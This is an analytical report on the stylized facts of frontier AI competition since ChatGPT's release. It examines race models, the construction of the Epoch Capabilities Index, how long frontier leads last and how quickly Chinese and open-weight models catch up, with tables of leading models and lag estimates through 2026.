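# Stylized facts of frontier AI competition since 2022 and the race models they test

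## What are stylized facts, and why do race models need them?

A stylized fact is a broad regularity in data, stated simply, that holds well enough for economists to expect a model to reproduce it. A common example is "education raises lifetime income." Some people with doctorates earn less over their lives than they would have without one, because they gave up years of pay, but the statement still holds because it describes a tendency across a population.

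A race model is a formal model in which rivals choose how fast, and often how safely, to develop AI while each gains from being ahead. People use such models to argue about whether competition will push developers to neglect safety. Today the rivals are frontier firms, meaning companies whose best released model is at or near the highest measured capability at the time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many race models make their most important predictions about how a race ends, and those can't be tested yet because the current race has not ended. The available evidence is how these firms have competed since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. If a model does not fit this evidence, there is little reason to trust its predictions about how the race ends.

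### Facts first, theory second

The term "stylized facts" comes from growth economics. In 1961 the economist Nicholas Kaldor listed six regularities from the historical statistics, called them "a stylized view of the facts", and asked theorists to account for them. Over long periods, output per worker and capital per worker each grow at a roughly constant rate. The ratio of capital to output holds roughly steady, as do the rate of return on investment and the split of national income between labour and capital. Countries differ by 2 to 5 percent in how fast their productivity and output grow.

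Fixing the list of facts before building a model prevents a theorist from picking evidence to suit the model. For example, a growth model in which capital's share of income drifts towards 100% fails, however plausible its assumptions. Kaldor claimed constancy only for long averages, because growth rates and income shares swing over the business cycle.

The items on such a list can overlap. The return on capital equals capital's share of income divided by the capital–output ratio, so if the share and the ratio are constant, the return must be too. A theory that matches all three has therefore passed only two independent tests. Similarly, if AI followers catch up fast, then leads, measured in months, are short almost by definition, and a model should not get credit twice for matching both facts.

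Kaldor used quantities from national accounts, which had agreed definitions. AI competition has no such quantities, so a claim such as "leads are short" means little until someone defines a lead. A workable definition is the gap between the best model and a rival's best, measured in index points or months. "Near the frontier" needs a cut-off, and different cut-offs give different lists of firms. Such claims also need dates, since a pattern from 2023 may no longer hold by 2026.

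A stylized fact should also hold when capability is measured differently. The usual measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score that the research institute Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models. Epoch AI found an average rank correlation of 0.73 across 15 benchmarks (1 would mean that every benchmark ranked the models in the same order), which is decent support for using a single score. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of the models that academic papers evaluate, includes a more direct check. Two of its results, based on gaps in ECI, kept the same sign on a rival index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, although that index covered only 55% of the 18,574 papers. Agreement in sign is a fairly weak kind of stability, because it supports the claim that a gap exists but doesn't establish its size.

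Finally, a stylized fact should come with its known exceptions. Anyone who says that leads are short, for example, should add that OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top ECI score far longer than any model since.

### The parts of a race model

Industrial economists have a standard framework for firms that compete through investment. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan, 2021) presents the Ericson and Pakes version, in which N firms compete over discrete periods. In each period, a firm earns a profit that depends on the state of the market, such as the quality of every firm's product, and pays for an investment that changes the state later on. Each firm maximises its expected discounted profits. In equilibrium, each firm's plan is its best reply to the other firms' plans, and the plans depend only on features of the current state that affect payoffs.

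A generic AI race model adds a safety choice and a chance of catastrophe. In one simple form, the value of the race to firm i in state x is

Vᵢ(x) = max { rᵢ(x) − c(vᵢ, sᵢ) + β · (1 − h(v, s)) · E[Vᵢ(x′)] }

The players are the firms, and the state x describes how capable each firm's AI is. Firm i chooses its speed vᵢ and its safety effort sᵢ, at cost c. The prize rᵢ is what the firm earns from its position, which is a stream of profits in some models and one large payoff for the first firm to cross a finish line in others. The discount factor β makes later payoffs count for less, and x′ is the next state, which depends on every firm's speed. The hazard h is the chance of a catastrophe in this step, after which (in this version) every firm gets nothing. Because h depends on all the firms' speed and safety effort, it is a common hazard, meaning a risk that one developer creates and all developers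 bear. The last part of the model is information, which is what a firm knows about its rivals' progress and about how dangerous its own system is.

The available record is much more informative about some of these parts than others. Benchmarks give a rough measure of x, and release dates give some information about v, but there is almost no evidence about the hazard h. Even if the chance of catastrophe were a constant 50% a year, four years without one would occur about 6% of the time, so the lack of a catastrophe alone could not reject even that absurdly high figure at the usual 5% level. The hazard also presumably changes as capabilities grow, which makes the early years a poor guide to later ones.

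No firm has crossed the kind of finish line these models describe, after which rivals can no longer catch up. There are therefore no data to test claims about who wins or how often the winner's system is unsafe, and a single finished race would supply only one observation. Researchers who study other industries have more to work with. The survey by Aguirregabiria and colleagues covers work on Intel and AMD's competition in microprocessors and on innovation in hard drives, where firms made the same kinds of decision repeatedly.

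Early industrial economists looked for associations between market structure and outcomes, but the survey warns that market structure is itself the result of firms' decisions. The same is true of the number of frontier firms and the gaps between them. A race model that assumes two firms from the start therefore cannot explain why so few lead.

### How the ECI makes one score out of many tests

A single benchmark is a poor yardstick for a race. Models soon score near 100% on it, and two models often have not taken the same tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with both problems by borrowing from educational testing, where examiners compare students who sat different exams. They gave every model a capability C, and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α:

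expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the benchmark's slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale. To raise its expected score from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more points of capability on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. The steeper benchmark is better at separating models with similar capabilities, but it covers a narrower range.

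Ho and colleagues estimated all the unknowns in one joint fit, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that share no benchmark can still be compared if each shares one with a third model. The predicted scores stay the same if every C and D shifts by the same constant, or if they are all multiplied by a constant and the slopes are divided by it. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI noted that when it launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon that the evaluation organisation METR measures, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete.

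The scores have wide error bands. In data of 1 September 2026, Epoch AI put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 162.5 (90% interval 159.3 to 165.8) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7 (159.0 to 164.9). An earlier edition of the index had GPT-5.5 Pro ahead, 161.3 to 161.0. Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results arrive, which shifts old scores slightly, and here the shift was enough to change the leader. Counting each new highest score as a change of leader therefore includes some changes that are due to chance.

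Part of the error comes from thin data, since a model can enter the index with as few as four usable benchmark scores, and part comes from saturation. The sensitivity of an expected score p to capability is αp(1 − p), which falls from 0.25α at a score of 50% to about 0.05α at 95%, so the same noise in a test result produces an error in estimated capability about five times as large. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a toy model of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in which a score of 50% determines capability to within 0.75 points but a score of 95% only to within 4. The newest and strongest models, which matter most for a race, are the most likely to score in the range where capability estimates are least precise.

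The single score predicts results fairly well on benchmarks with plenty of data. Ho and colleagues report an average R² of 0.81 on those with more than 40 scores. But it misses specialisation. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that requires reading images, while some Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Two firms with equal scores may therefore be ahead in different things.

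*General capability* raises the deeper objection that modelling assumptions determine the spacing of the scale, so the step from 150 to 155 may not be as large as the step from 130 to 135. This seems right, and is a good reason to measure gaps in months where possible.

### From points to months

The quick way to convert a gap from points to months is to divide it by the rate at which the best score is rising. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gap of 8 points comes to just under 7 months. The older models that do not reason step by step before answering improved by 6 points a year, and at that rate the same gap would be 16 months. A lead can therefore shrink in months while staying the same in points, because everyone is improving faster. This method also has the spacing problem, since it treats all points as equal.

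The other way is to count how far back one must go to find a leading model no better than the follower's best model today. Epoch AI did this for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. To allow for error, it resampled the benchmark scores many times, refitted the index each time, and compared the two models within the same resample, so that errors common to both tend to cancel. It counted the open model as level with the leader if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of resamples. The average gap was 8 points, or four months. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's own estimate to be strictly higher, the lag was six months. The same 8-point gap can therefore be four, six or seven months, so a lag is hard to interpret without the rule used to calculate it.

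Measuring the gap in calendar time uses only the order of the models and their dates, so it largely avoids the objection about spacing. But it only shows how long followers took to match past leaders. *How far behind are open models?* separates this from the question of when followers will match today's leader, which is usually what people want to know and which nobody can answer yet.

Both methods share two weaknesses. Developers can tune their models to public benchmarks, and Epoch AI points to evidence that open-weight developers do this more, which would make them look closer to the frontier than they are. Leading firms also do not always release their most capable models, and the index covers only models they have let others test, so it can miss capabilities that a race model would include in x.

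### The window and the candidate facts

Starting in November 2022 is a judgement call. AI companies competed before then, but ChatGPT's release that month made the commercial prize clear to all of them, and race models assume that rivals know there is something to win. The capability data start slightly later. The public ECI has no models from before 2023, and Epoch AI begins its series of leaders with GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 because the scores of earlier models are very noisy.

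By October 2026, the record covers just under four years of conduct and about three and a half years of measured capability, and the pace of progress changed partway through. Epoch AI ties the change to the first reasoning models in September 2024. Ho and colleagues date it to April 2024, but their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none. On either date, each regime has lasted no more than about two and a half years. Kaldor could average over business cycles, but in a record this short, one long-lived model or one bad year for a single firm can move an average a good deal, so the stylized facts are provisional.

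This report covers six stylized facts. The ECI helps measure leads, catch-up and membership of the frontier. Evidence on safety spending, frameworks and slowdowns is patchier and comes mostly from company disclosures and news reporting.

1. Leads at the frontier are short.
2. Followers match a leader's capabilities within months.
3. A small set of firms holds the frontier.
4. Frontier firms appear to devote a modest share of their money, computing power and staff to making AI safe.
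5. Most frontier firms have adopted a voluntary safety framework, a published policy that names dangerous capability levels and commits the company to a response when a model reaches them.
6. Frontier firms occasionally slow down, by delaying a release or pausing training.

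## How long does the lead at the frontier last?

Individual models usually lose the top score within weeks, but OpenAI has had the top-scoring model for most of the time since March 2023.

Epoch AI published the best-known figures in *The Epoch Brief* in July 2026. It counts a model as the leader from its release until the release of the next model with a higher ECI score. By this measure, GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at 98 days. From Claude 3 Opus to June 2026, 17 models held the lead, for a median of about seven weeks each. Many of them replaced a model from the same firm, so it is misleading to say that the lead changed hands 17 times, as The Decoder's news report *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* does. The Decoder took the changes as a sign of much fiercer competition.

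### Models and firms

The table below repeats the count on Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026 and adds GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing two days later. The tenures are calculated from the release dates. Astra's score is the one SentiSense's *GPT-6 Astra is cheaper than Anthropic's best, not smarter* reported at launch, and it can change when the index is refitted.

| Model | Firm | Took the lead | ECI score (90% interval) | Days in the lead |
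|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 14 Mar 2023 | 126.2 (120.8–130.1) | 352 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 29 Feb 2024 | 126.5 (122.1–128.9) | 40 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 9 Apr 2024 | 127.6 (123.0–128.8) | 34 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 13 May 2024 | 128.8 (124.2–130.7) | 38 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 20 Jun 2024 | 130.0 (fixed) | 84 |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | 12 Sep 2024 | 136.6 (133.0–138.0) | 96 |
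| o1 | OpenAI | 17 Dec 2024 | 142.7 (140.9–143.7) | 104 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 31 Mar 2025 | 144.6 (142.6–147.3) | 16 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 16 Apr 2025 | 147.1 (145.3–148.5) | 55 |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | 10 Jun 2025 | 147.5 (146.0–151.3) | 58 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 Aug 2025 | 150.0 (fixed) | 61 |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 7 Oct 2025 | 150.3 (148.9–152.5) | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 Nov 2025 | 153.1 (151.3–155.1) | 23 |
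| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 Dec 2025 | 155.1 (153.0–157.2) | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 Feb 2026 | 156.2 (153.7–159.7) | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 Mar 2026 | 158.6 (156.1–161.2) | 49 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 Apr 2026 | 161.7 (159.0–164.9) | 47 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 Jun 2026 | 162.5 (159.3–165.8) | 86 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 3 Sep 2026 | 169 at launch | not known |

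The median of the 17 completed tenures after GPT-4's is 49 days, consistent with the seven-week figure. Epoch AI now dates Gemini 2.5 Pro to 31 March 2025, six days later than its figure for o1 implied, which lengthens o1's tenure to 104 days. The July list also had 17 tenures, but it ended with GPT-5.5 Pro still in front, whereas the seventeenth here is Claude Fable 5's, so the two lists differ by at least one model. Fable 5's 86 days may be slightly too many, because the best score before Astra, which SentiSense put at 163, could belong to Fable 5 after a refit or to its successor, Fable 5.1. Anthropic kept the lead until Astra in either case.

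In 8 of the 17 changes in the leading model up to Fable 5, OpenAI overtook its own model. Only 9 moved the lead to another firm. Astra was the 18th change and the 10th to move the lead between firms. OpenAI lost the lead five times and regained it each time. Anthropic held it for 40, 84 and 86 days and Google for 16 and 23, and neither has taken it from the other. After GPT-4's year in the lead, OpenAI's completed spells lasted 72, 200, 216 and 180 days.

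From 14 March 2023 to 9 June 2026, OpenAI had the top score on 1,020 of 1,183 days, or 86%. (With the earlier date for Gemini 2.5 Pro, it is 1,014 days, still 86%.) If we include the summer when Fable 5 led, OpenAI's share falls to 80% of 1,269 days, compared with 17% for Anthropic and 3% for Google. Part of OpenAI's share comes from GPT-4's long time at the top, but OpenAI also led on 73% of the days after that ended.

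The seven-week median thus partly reflects how often OpenAI releases models. GPT-5.3 Codex led for only 28 days because OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro before any rival had caught up. Competition presumably influences that pace of release, but a firm that replaces its own best model hasn't lost its lead. The players in a race model are firms, so the spells by firm are better evidence for testing one than the spells by AI model.

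There is also little sign that tenures have kept getting shorter. The median fell from 62 days for models that took the lead in 2024 to 55 days for 2025 and 48 days for 2026, but each year has only four to seven models. The only large drop came when GPT-4's year in the lead ended. The Decoder also wrote that the jumps between leaders have become faster but smaller, which is partly right. The median step since o1 is 2.0 points, well below the 6.6 and 6.0 points of o1-mini and o1, but above all four steps between GPT-4 and o1-mini, which ranged from 0.3 to 1.2 points.

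Globaia, which charts the same data, counts 12 changes of lead between firms and reports a best score of 174. Its count is two higher than the count up to Astra, and the score is well above Astra's at launch, so later releases have probably moved the lead again.

### How large the leads are

We can measure the size of a lead, as distinct from how long it lasts, by comparing each new leader in Epoch AI's table with the best model that any other firm had released by the day it took the lead.

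On this measure, o1 had the largest lead since GPT-4's year. It started 7.5 points ahead of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is a little over six months of progress at the current rate of 14 points a year. GPT-5 started 3.1 points ahead of xAI's Grok 4. GPT-5.5 Pro started 5.8 points, or about five months, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7, and Astra started about 6 points ahead of Anthropic's best model. Fable 5 started less than 1 point, or about three weeks, ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro.

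Bigger leads did not always last longer. GPT-5.5 Pro led by 5.8 points but lost the top score after 47 days, because Anthropic raised its own best score by more than 6 points in that time, first with Claude Opus 4.8 and then with Fable 5. Fable 5 then led for 86 days by less than a point. Time in front is a poor guide to the size of a lead because it depends on when rivals release models, and those releases come in jumps.

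### How many of the changes are real?

Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's tenure by 0.3 points, at a time when the 90% intervals of the two scores were about 7 and 9 points wide. Intervals have narrowed since, to around 4 to 6 points for most recent leaders, but the typical step of 2 points is still smaller than that. Of the 17 new leaders up to Fable 5, only o1-mini and o1 had an interval that lay wholly above that of the model they replaced. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which o1-mini replaced, has a fixed score instead of an interval.)

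The count by firm also depends on which of Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro is ranked higher, because their scores are close. Fable 5 was ahead in mid-June, when ProPakistani reported Anthropic's first lead since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, behind in July, and ahead again by 1 September. Under the July ordering, OpenAI would not have lost the lead between December 2025 and Astra, and its share of the days would be 87% instead of 80%.

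Under a stricter rule, a model takes the lead only if its whole interval lies above the current leader's. The lead then changes 6 times by 1 September 2026 instead of 17, passing in turn to o1-mini, o1, o3, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro. (This count treats GPT-5's score as exact, since the scale is fixed there.) GPT-4 keeps the lead for 548 days, and the next five leaders keep it for 96 to 120 days, with a median of 107. GPT-5.4 Pro still led after 180 days. The lead moves between firms only twice, to Google in November 2025 and back to OpenAI in March 2026, and Anthropic never leads under this rule.

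The stricter rule errs in the other direction because it can miss real changes in the lead. Two models' intervals can overlap even when the difference between the models is real, and errors that affect both models alike partly cancel in a comparison. Epoch AI expects that counting only statistically significant changes would lengthen several tenures "moderately". A typical tenure seems to be between seven and fifteen weeks.

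The length of GPT-4's lead is uncertain too. A version of GPT-4 Turbo that the table dates to January 2024 scores only 0.2 points below GPT-4, so a slight change in the scores after a refit could cut GPT-4's time in the lead to 317 days. OpenAI would still have kept the lead, since GPT-4 Turbo is also its model. Under either rule, GPT-4 led for far longer than any later model.

The series also measures the lead in hindsight, since Epoch AI only launched the index in October 2025 and each refit rescores old AI models. In 2024, people at the firms saw separate benchmark results and may have disagreed about who was ahead. In many race models, firms speed up or cut safety effort in response to where they believe their rivals are. For those race models, the perceived lead matters more than the one a later index calculates, but there is no comparable series of perceived leads.

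### A second index gives a different leader

The Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis (2026) also combines many tests into one score, but gives more weight to economically useful tasks. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reported that in July 2026 the index ranked Claude Opus 5 first with 61 points, followed by Fable 5 with 60 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 59. The ECI ranked Fable 5 above Opus 5, but both indices put Anthropic first.

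In September, different firms led on the ECI and the Intelligence Index. Astra beat the previous ECI record by about 6 points. On the same day, according to SentiSense, it scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, about five points behind Fable 5.1 and level with GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model it replaced.

On 4 September, Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond, a science test on which models had reached the ceiling, from the index and added two tests of professional work. It also raised the weight of private test sets, which developers can't tune their models to, from 20% to 40%. Astra was now 4 points above GPT-5.6 Sol but still behind Fable 5.1. By 9 September, Artificial Analysis had Astra tied with Fable 5.1 and 6 points above GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had gone from clearly second to joint first within a week of its launch. OpenAI had presumably not changed the model in that time, so most of the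 movement must have come from the measurement.

Launch pages are less useful because developers choose which tests to show. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on a test of multistep professional work, but Artificial Analysis ranked Astra second overall.

The claim that only three firms have ever led also depends on the index. The LMArena leaderboard gives models chess-style ratings based on users' votes between two anonymous answers. Zero Shot Press' self-published *The November Revolution* (2026) reports that xAI's Grok 4.1 took first place there in November 2025 with 1,483 points, and that Google's Gemini 3 passed it less than a day later with 1,501. xAI has never led on the ECI, but it came close with Grok 4, which came out in July 2025 and scored 146.9 against o3-pro's 147.5,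 a difference well within the error band.

So the finding that OpenAI has led 80% of the time is specific to the ECI. On the dates above between July and November 2026, OpenAI never held sole first place on the Intelligence Index. On both indices, OpenAI and Anthropic were the top two firms in this period, and the gap between them was usually small apart from Astra's first days.

### What released models hide

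All of these series cover only released models, and firms have better models before they release them. The clearest case is o3. According to Epoch AI's data, OpenAI announced it on 20 December 2024, three days after o1 took the lead, and released it almost four months later. Dating o3 from its announcement cuts o1's tenure from 104 days to 3 and raises o3's from 55 to 172. It also removes Google's first spell in the lead, because Gemini 2.5 Pro scored lower than o3, and widens OpenAI's lead over the best rival at the end of 2024 from 7.5 points to about 12. This dating probably overstates the hidden lead, since OpenAI may have improved o3 before releasing it.

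In spring 2026 the lab holding back a model was a follower, Anthropic. It announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and, according to Epoch AI, gave it to partners so that they could find and fix software bugs before any public release. The public ECI lists the model without a score. In the table, OpenAI is ahead throughout that spring, with Anthropic's best released model 5.8 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro in late April. Mythos Preview may have closed some or all of that gap. Epoch AI counted around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities that 21 large organisations disclosed in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. That is decent evidence of unusual ability in one field, but not of where the model would have ranked overall.

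A public release can also be weaker than the system behind it. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that the two are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is open to everyone and hands risky requests to an older Opus model, while only vetted organisations can use Mythos. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how this arrangement made the previous generation hard to evaluate. Outsiders could not test Mythos 5, and evaluators of Fable 5 had to either count its refusals as failures or let the older model answer, which it did on about 8% of Intelligence Index tasks. Neither method measures the best model Anthropic had.

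The count of days also includes any days when nobody could use the leading model. Acta Verum's *Fable 5 vs Opus 4.8 vs GPT-5.5 vs Gemini Pro*, a weak source, reports that the US government ordered Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after its release, over export control and national security. If that is right, the public had no access to Fable 5 for some of its 86 days in the lead.

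Measured leads are distorted when firms differ in how long they wait to release a finished model. If every firm waited three months, the measured leads would be correct but three months out of date. If the leader holds its models back longer than its rivals do, the measured lead is too small, and if a follower holds its models back longer, the measured lead is too large. The cases of o3 and Mythos Preview suggest that delays vary by months, which is as long as most of the leads.

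Outsiders have little evidence here. Anthropic has its own version of the ECI, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. Anthropic also can't run those benchmarks on its rivals' unreleased models, so its own view of the race is similarly incomplete.

Unreleased models matter more to a race if firms use them to build their next models. Denar's *Anthropic шокираше*, a Macedonian news report from November 2026, relayed METR's finding, subject to many uncertainties, that Anthropic's internal models roughly double the pace of its AI progress. It added that selected partners had used Fable 5.2 for some time before its release. Mediasat reported that an earlier internal research version of Claude took 11 days to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into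 a form that a computer can check, and that a team of 1,000 Fable 5.2 agents later did it in 30 hours. In a race model, the state x that determines a firm's next step should therefore be the firm's in-house capability, which the public series measures only after a delay of unknown length.

### The fact in its most defensible form

The claim that "leads at the frontier are short" is too vague to test race models, but the evidence supports a more specific version. Between February 2024 and September 2026, a released model typically held the top ECI score for seven weeks, or about fifteen weeks if only clear differences count. No firm's best released model ever led its nearest rival's by more than about 8 points, or roughly half a year of progress. The top score changed firms 10 times, but OpenAI regained it after each loss, and most of OpenAI's spells at the top lasted about six months.

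The claim that gaps are small is the most secure, because it doesn't depend on who led on a given day. The claim about OpenAI is the least secure, given how the Intelligence Index ranked the same models in 2026. GPT-4's year-long lead is the known exception, and a race model should allow for one long early lead followed by much shorter ones.

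## How quickly do followers catch up?

A leader's closest rivals now tend to match it within about four months. The best Chinese and open-weight models usually take four to eight months.

The release dates in the table of leaders give the lags for the closest rivals. Anthropic took almost a year to pass GPT-4. Google later passed o1 and GPT-5, each after 3.4 months, and Anthropic passed GPT-5.5 Pro after a month and a half. In one case, a Chinese firm caught up before Anthropic did. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, four months after o1-mini, scores higher than o1-mini on the ECI. Anthropic first beat o1-mini a month after R1's release, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

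Most published measurements cover Chinese developers or open-weight models. The two groups now overlap heavily, because Chinese firms such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) make most of the leading open-weight models. Epoch AI measures their lag on the ECI, and its *Open-weight models* adds newer results on cyber skills and on reasoning about furniture assembly. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) ran its own tests on DeepSeek V4 Pro and on a later model, GLM-5.2, in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested only cyber skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Two blog posts, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) and *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), calculate lags from published scores.

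| Date | Followers | Measured on | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2025 | Best open-weight models, average | ECI | 3 | Epoch AI |
| Data to Dec 2025 | Best Chinese models, average since 2023 | ECI | 7 (range 4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's tests in five fields | 8 | CAISI |
| May 2026 | Best open-weight models, average since January | ECI | 4 | Epoch AI |
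| 2026 | Best open-weight models | 9 public and 8 private benchmarks | 4–6 public, 8–10 private | *How far behind are open models?* |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 | yaroslavvb |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | CAISI's tests | 6 overall, 4 on cyber | CAISI |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber tasks | 4–7 | UK AISI |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 | scaling01 |
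| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | ECI, unofficial estimate | 4.4–5.3 | scaling01 |
| Sept 2026 | Open-weight models | Furniture assembly | 7 | Epoch AI |
| Oct 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's cyber index | 6–7 | Epoch AI |

All of these lags look back to past leaders.

### Why the figures differ

The measured lag depends most on whether the tests are public or private. *How far behind are open models?* measured the time between a closed model first crossing a score threshold on a benchmark and an open model doing so. This lag was almost twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones. CAISI found a similar contrast for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked about as good as US models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's tests it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. It trailed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by 7 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified,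 a public coding test, and by 34 on PortBench, a private one in which models rewrite command-line tools in another programming language.

This is likely because developers tune their models to public tests. But private tests can exaggerate the lag. Evaluators often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and faulty hosting can lower the scores without anyone noticing.

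Lags also vary by skill. In November 2025, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking against Claude Opus 4, then about six months old. The Chinese model did better on graduate-level science questions (84% to 79%) and competition mathematics (84% to 67%), but solved fewer SWE-bench problems (56% to 67%). Even within cyber security, UK AISI found GLM-5.2 about four months behind on short tasks but almost seven months behind in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. UK AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence, because it has few such simulations and a model may stall in one because it can't sustain a long plan.

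Epoch AI estimates an average lag of three months for open-weight models and seven for Chinese ones. The difference probably comes in part from 2023 and early 2024, when Chinese firms did not yet lead in open-weight models, so the two averages cover different followers. When *How far behind are open models?* dropped all non-Chinese models from its data, the results barely changed for the period after Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, but the lag was clearly longer before that.

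Finally, a follower's lag depends on the day it is measured. The lag is shortest on the day the follower releases a model, then grows by a month every month until its next release. If each new model is four months behind at release and a new one comes out every three months, the average lag is 5.5 months. CAISI's figures describe single models around their release, whereas Epoch AI's open-weight figure for 2026 averages the lag over every day, so the two would differ even on identical tests.

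### From 8 points to four months

At 15 points a year, the frontier would take 6.4 months to gain the 8 points that separated open-weight models from the leader in early 2026. Epoch AI measured a shorter lag of four months, partly because the best score rises in uneven steps.

On 1 May 2026, a week after GPT-5.5 Pro took the lead with 161.7 points, a follower 8 points behind would have scored 153.7. The best model 6.4 months earlier, in mid-October 2025, was GPT-5 Pro, with only 150.3. The frontier had barely moved since August. It then jumped to 153.1 on 18 November with Gemini 3 Pro, and to 155.1 on 11 December with GPT-5.2 Pro. The follower would have ranked between those two models, so it would have been 4.6 to 5.4 months behind. GPT-5.5 Pro's release widened the gap by 3.1 points but did not lengthen the lag, because the lag depends only on when the frontier passed the follower's level.

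These effects partly cancel over several months, because the lag grows while the frontier stands still and the gap in points stays the same. Epoch AI's headline figure uses a loose rule for counting two models as level. Its stricter rule gave an average lag of six months, close to the 6.4 months from simple division, so most of the remaining difference comes from the looser rule. Under that rule, the follower in the example might have counted as level with GPT-5.3 Codex, which would cut its lag to 2.8 months.

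### The dispute over CAISI's method

CAISI estimates capability with the same kind of curve as the ECI, but it fits the curve to individual questions instead of whole benchmarks and does not estimate a slope. It then scales the scores so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a task where V4 Pro has an even chance, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

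Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026), a weak source, reports that commenters in a popular Hacker News thread called the evaluation a "hit piece" and objected to its held-out tests. The worry is understandable, because outsiders can't rerun a private test that CAISI wrote itself, and CAISI is part of a government that wants its country's firms to stay ahead.

The weighting seems to me more open to criticism than the secrecy. CAISI weighted five fields equally, but two of them, cyber and abstract reasoning, had only one test each among the nine it listed for V4 Pro. Each of those two tests therefore carried a fifth of the weight, and together with PortBench they carried half. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 percentage points on these three tests and was never more than 7 points behind on the other six.

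CAISI replies that it committed to its benchmarks in advance, which rules out cherry-picking but doesn't show that the weights were right. It also used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond, the science test, so faulty hosting is an unlikely explanation. There is still a good case for weighting the harder tests heavily, because V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored at least 90% on four of the other six, and those four can't separate the two models much. *How far behind are open models?* also supports CAISI's figure, with a lag of eight to ten months on private benchmarks, although the two analyses share a test. Eight months looks reasonable for unfamiliar problems but too long for the kinds of task that public benchmarks cover.

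The weighting also affects comparisons over time. CAISI's estimate of the lag fell from eight months for V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2, but the July tests no longer included abstract reasoning. On the seven non-cyber tests given to both models, their scores differed by at most about 2 percentage points. Much of the apparent improvement may therefore come from the change in tests and from GLM-5.2's better cyber results.

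### Did Kimi K3 catch up?

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. A day later, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in a ranking of front-end coding (building the visible part of a website). In Moonshot's own results, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks and Fable 5 on 12. As scaling01 pointed out, 24 of the 35 benchmarks tested vision or work as an agent, and none tested cyber skills or long documents.

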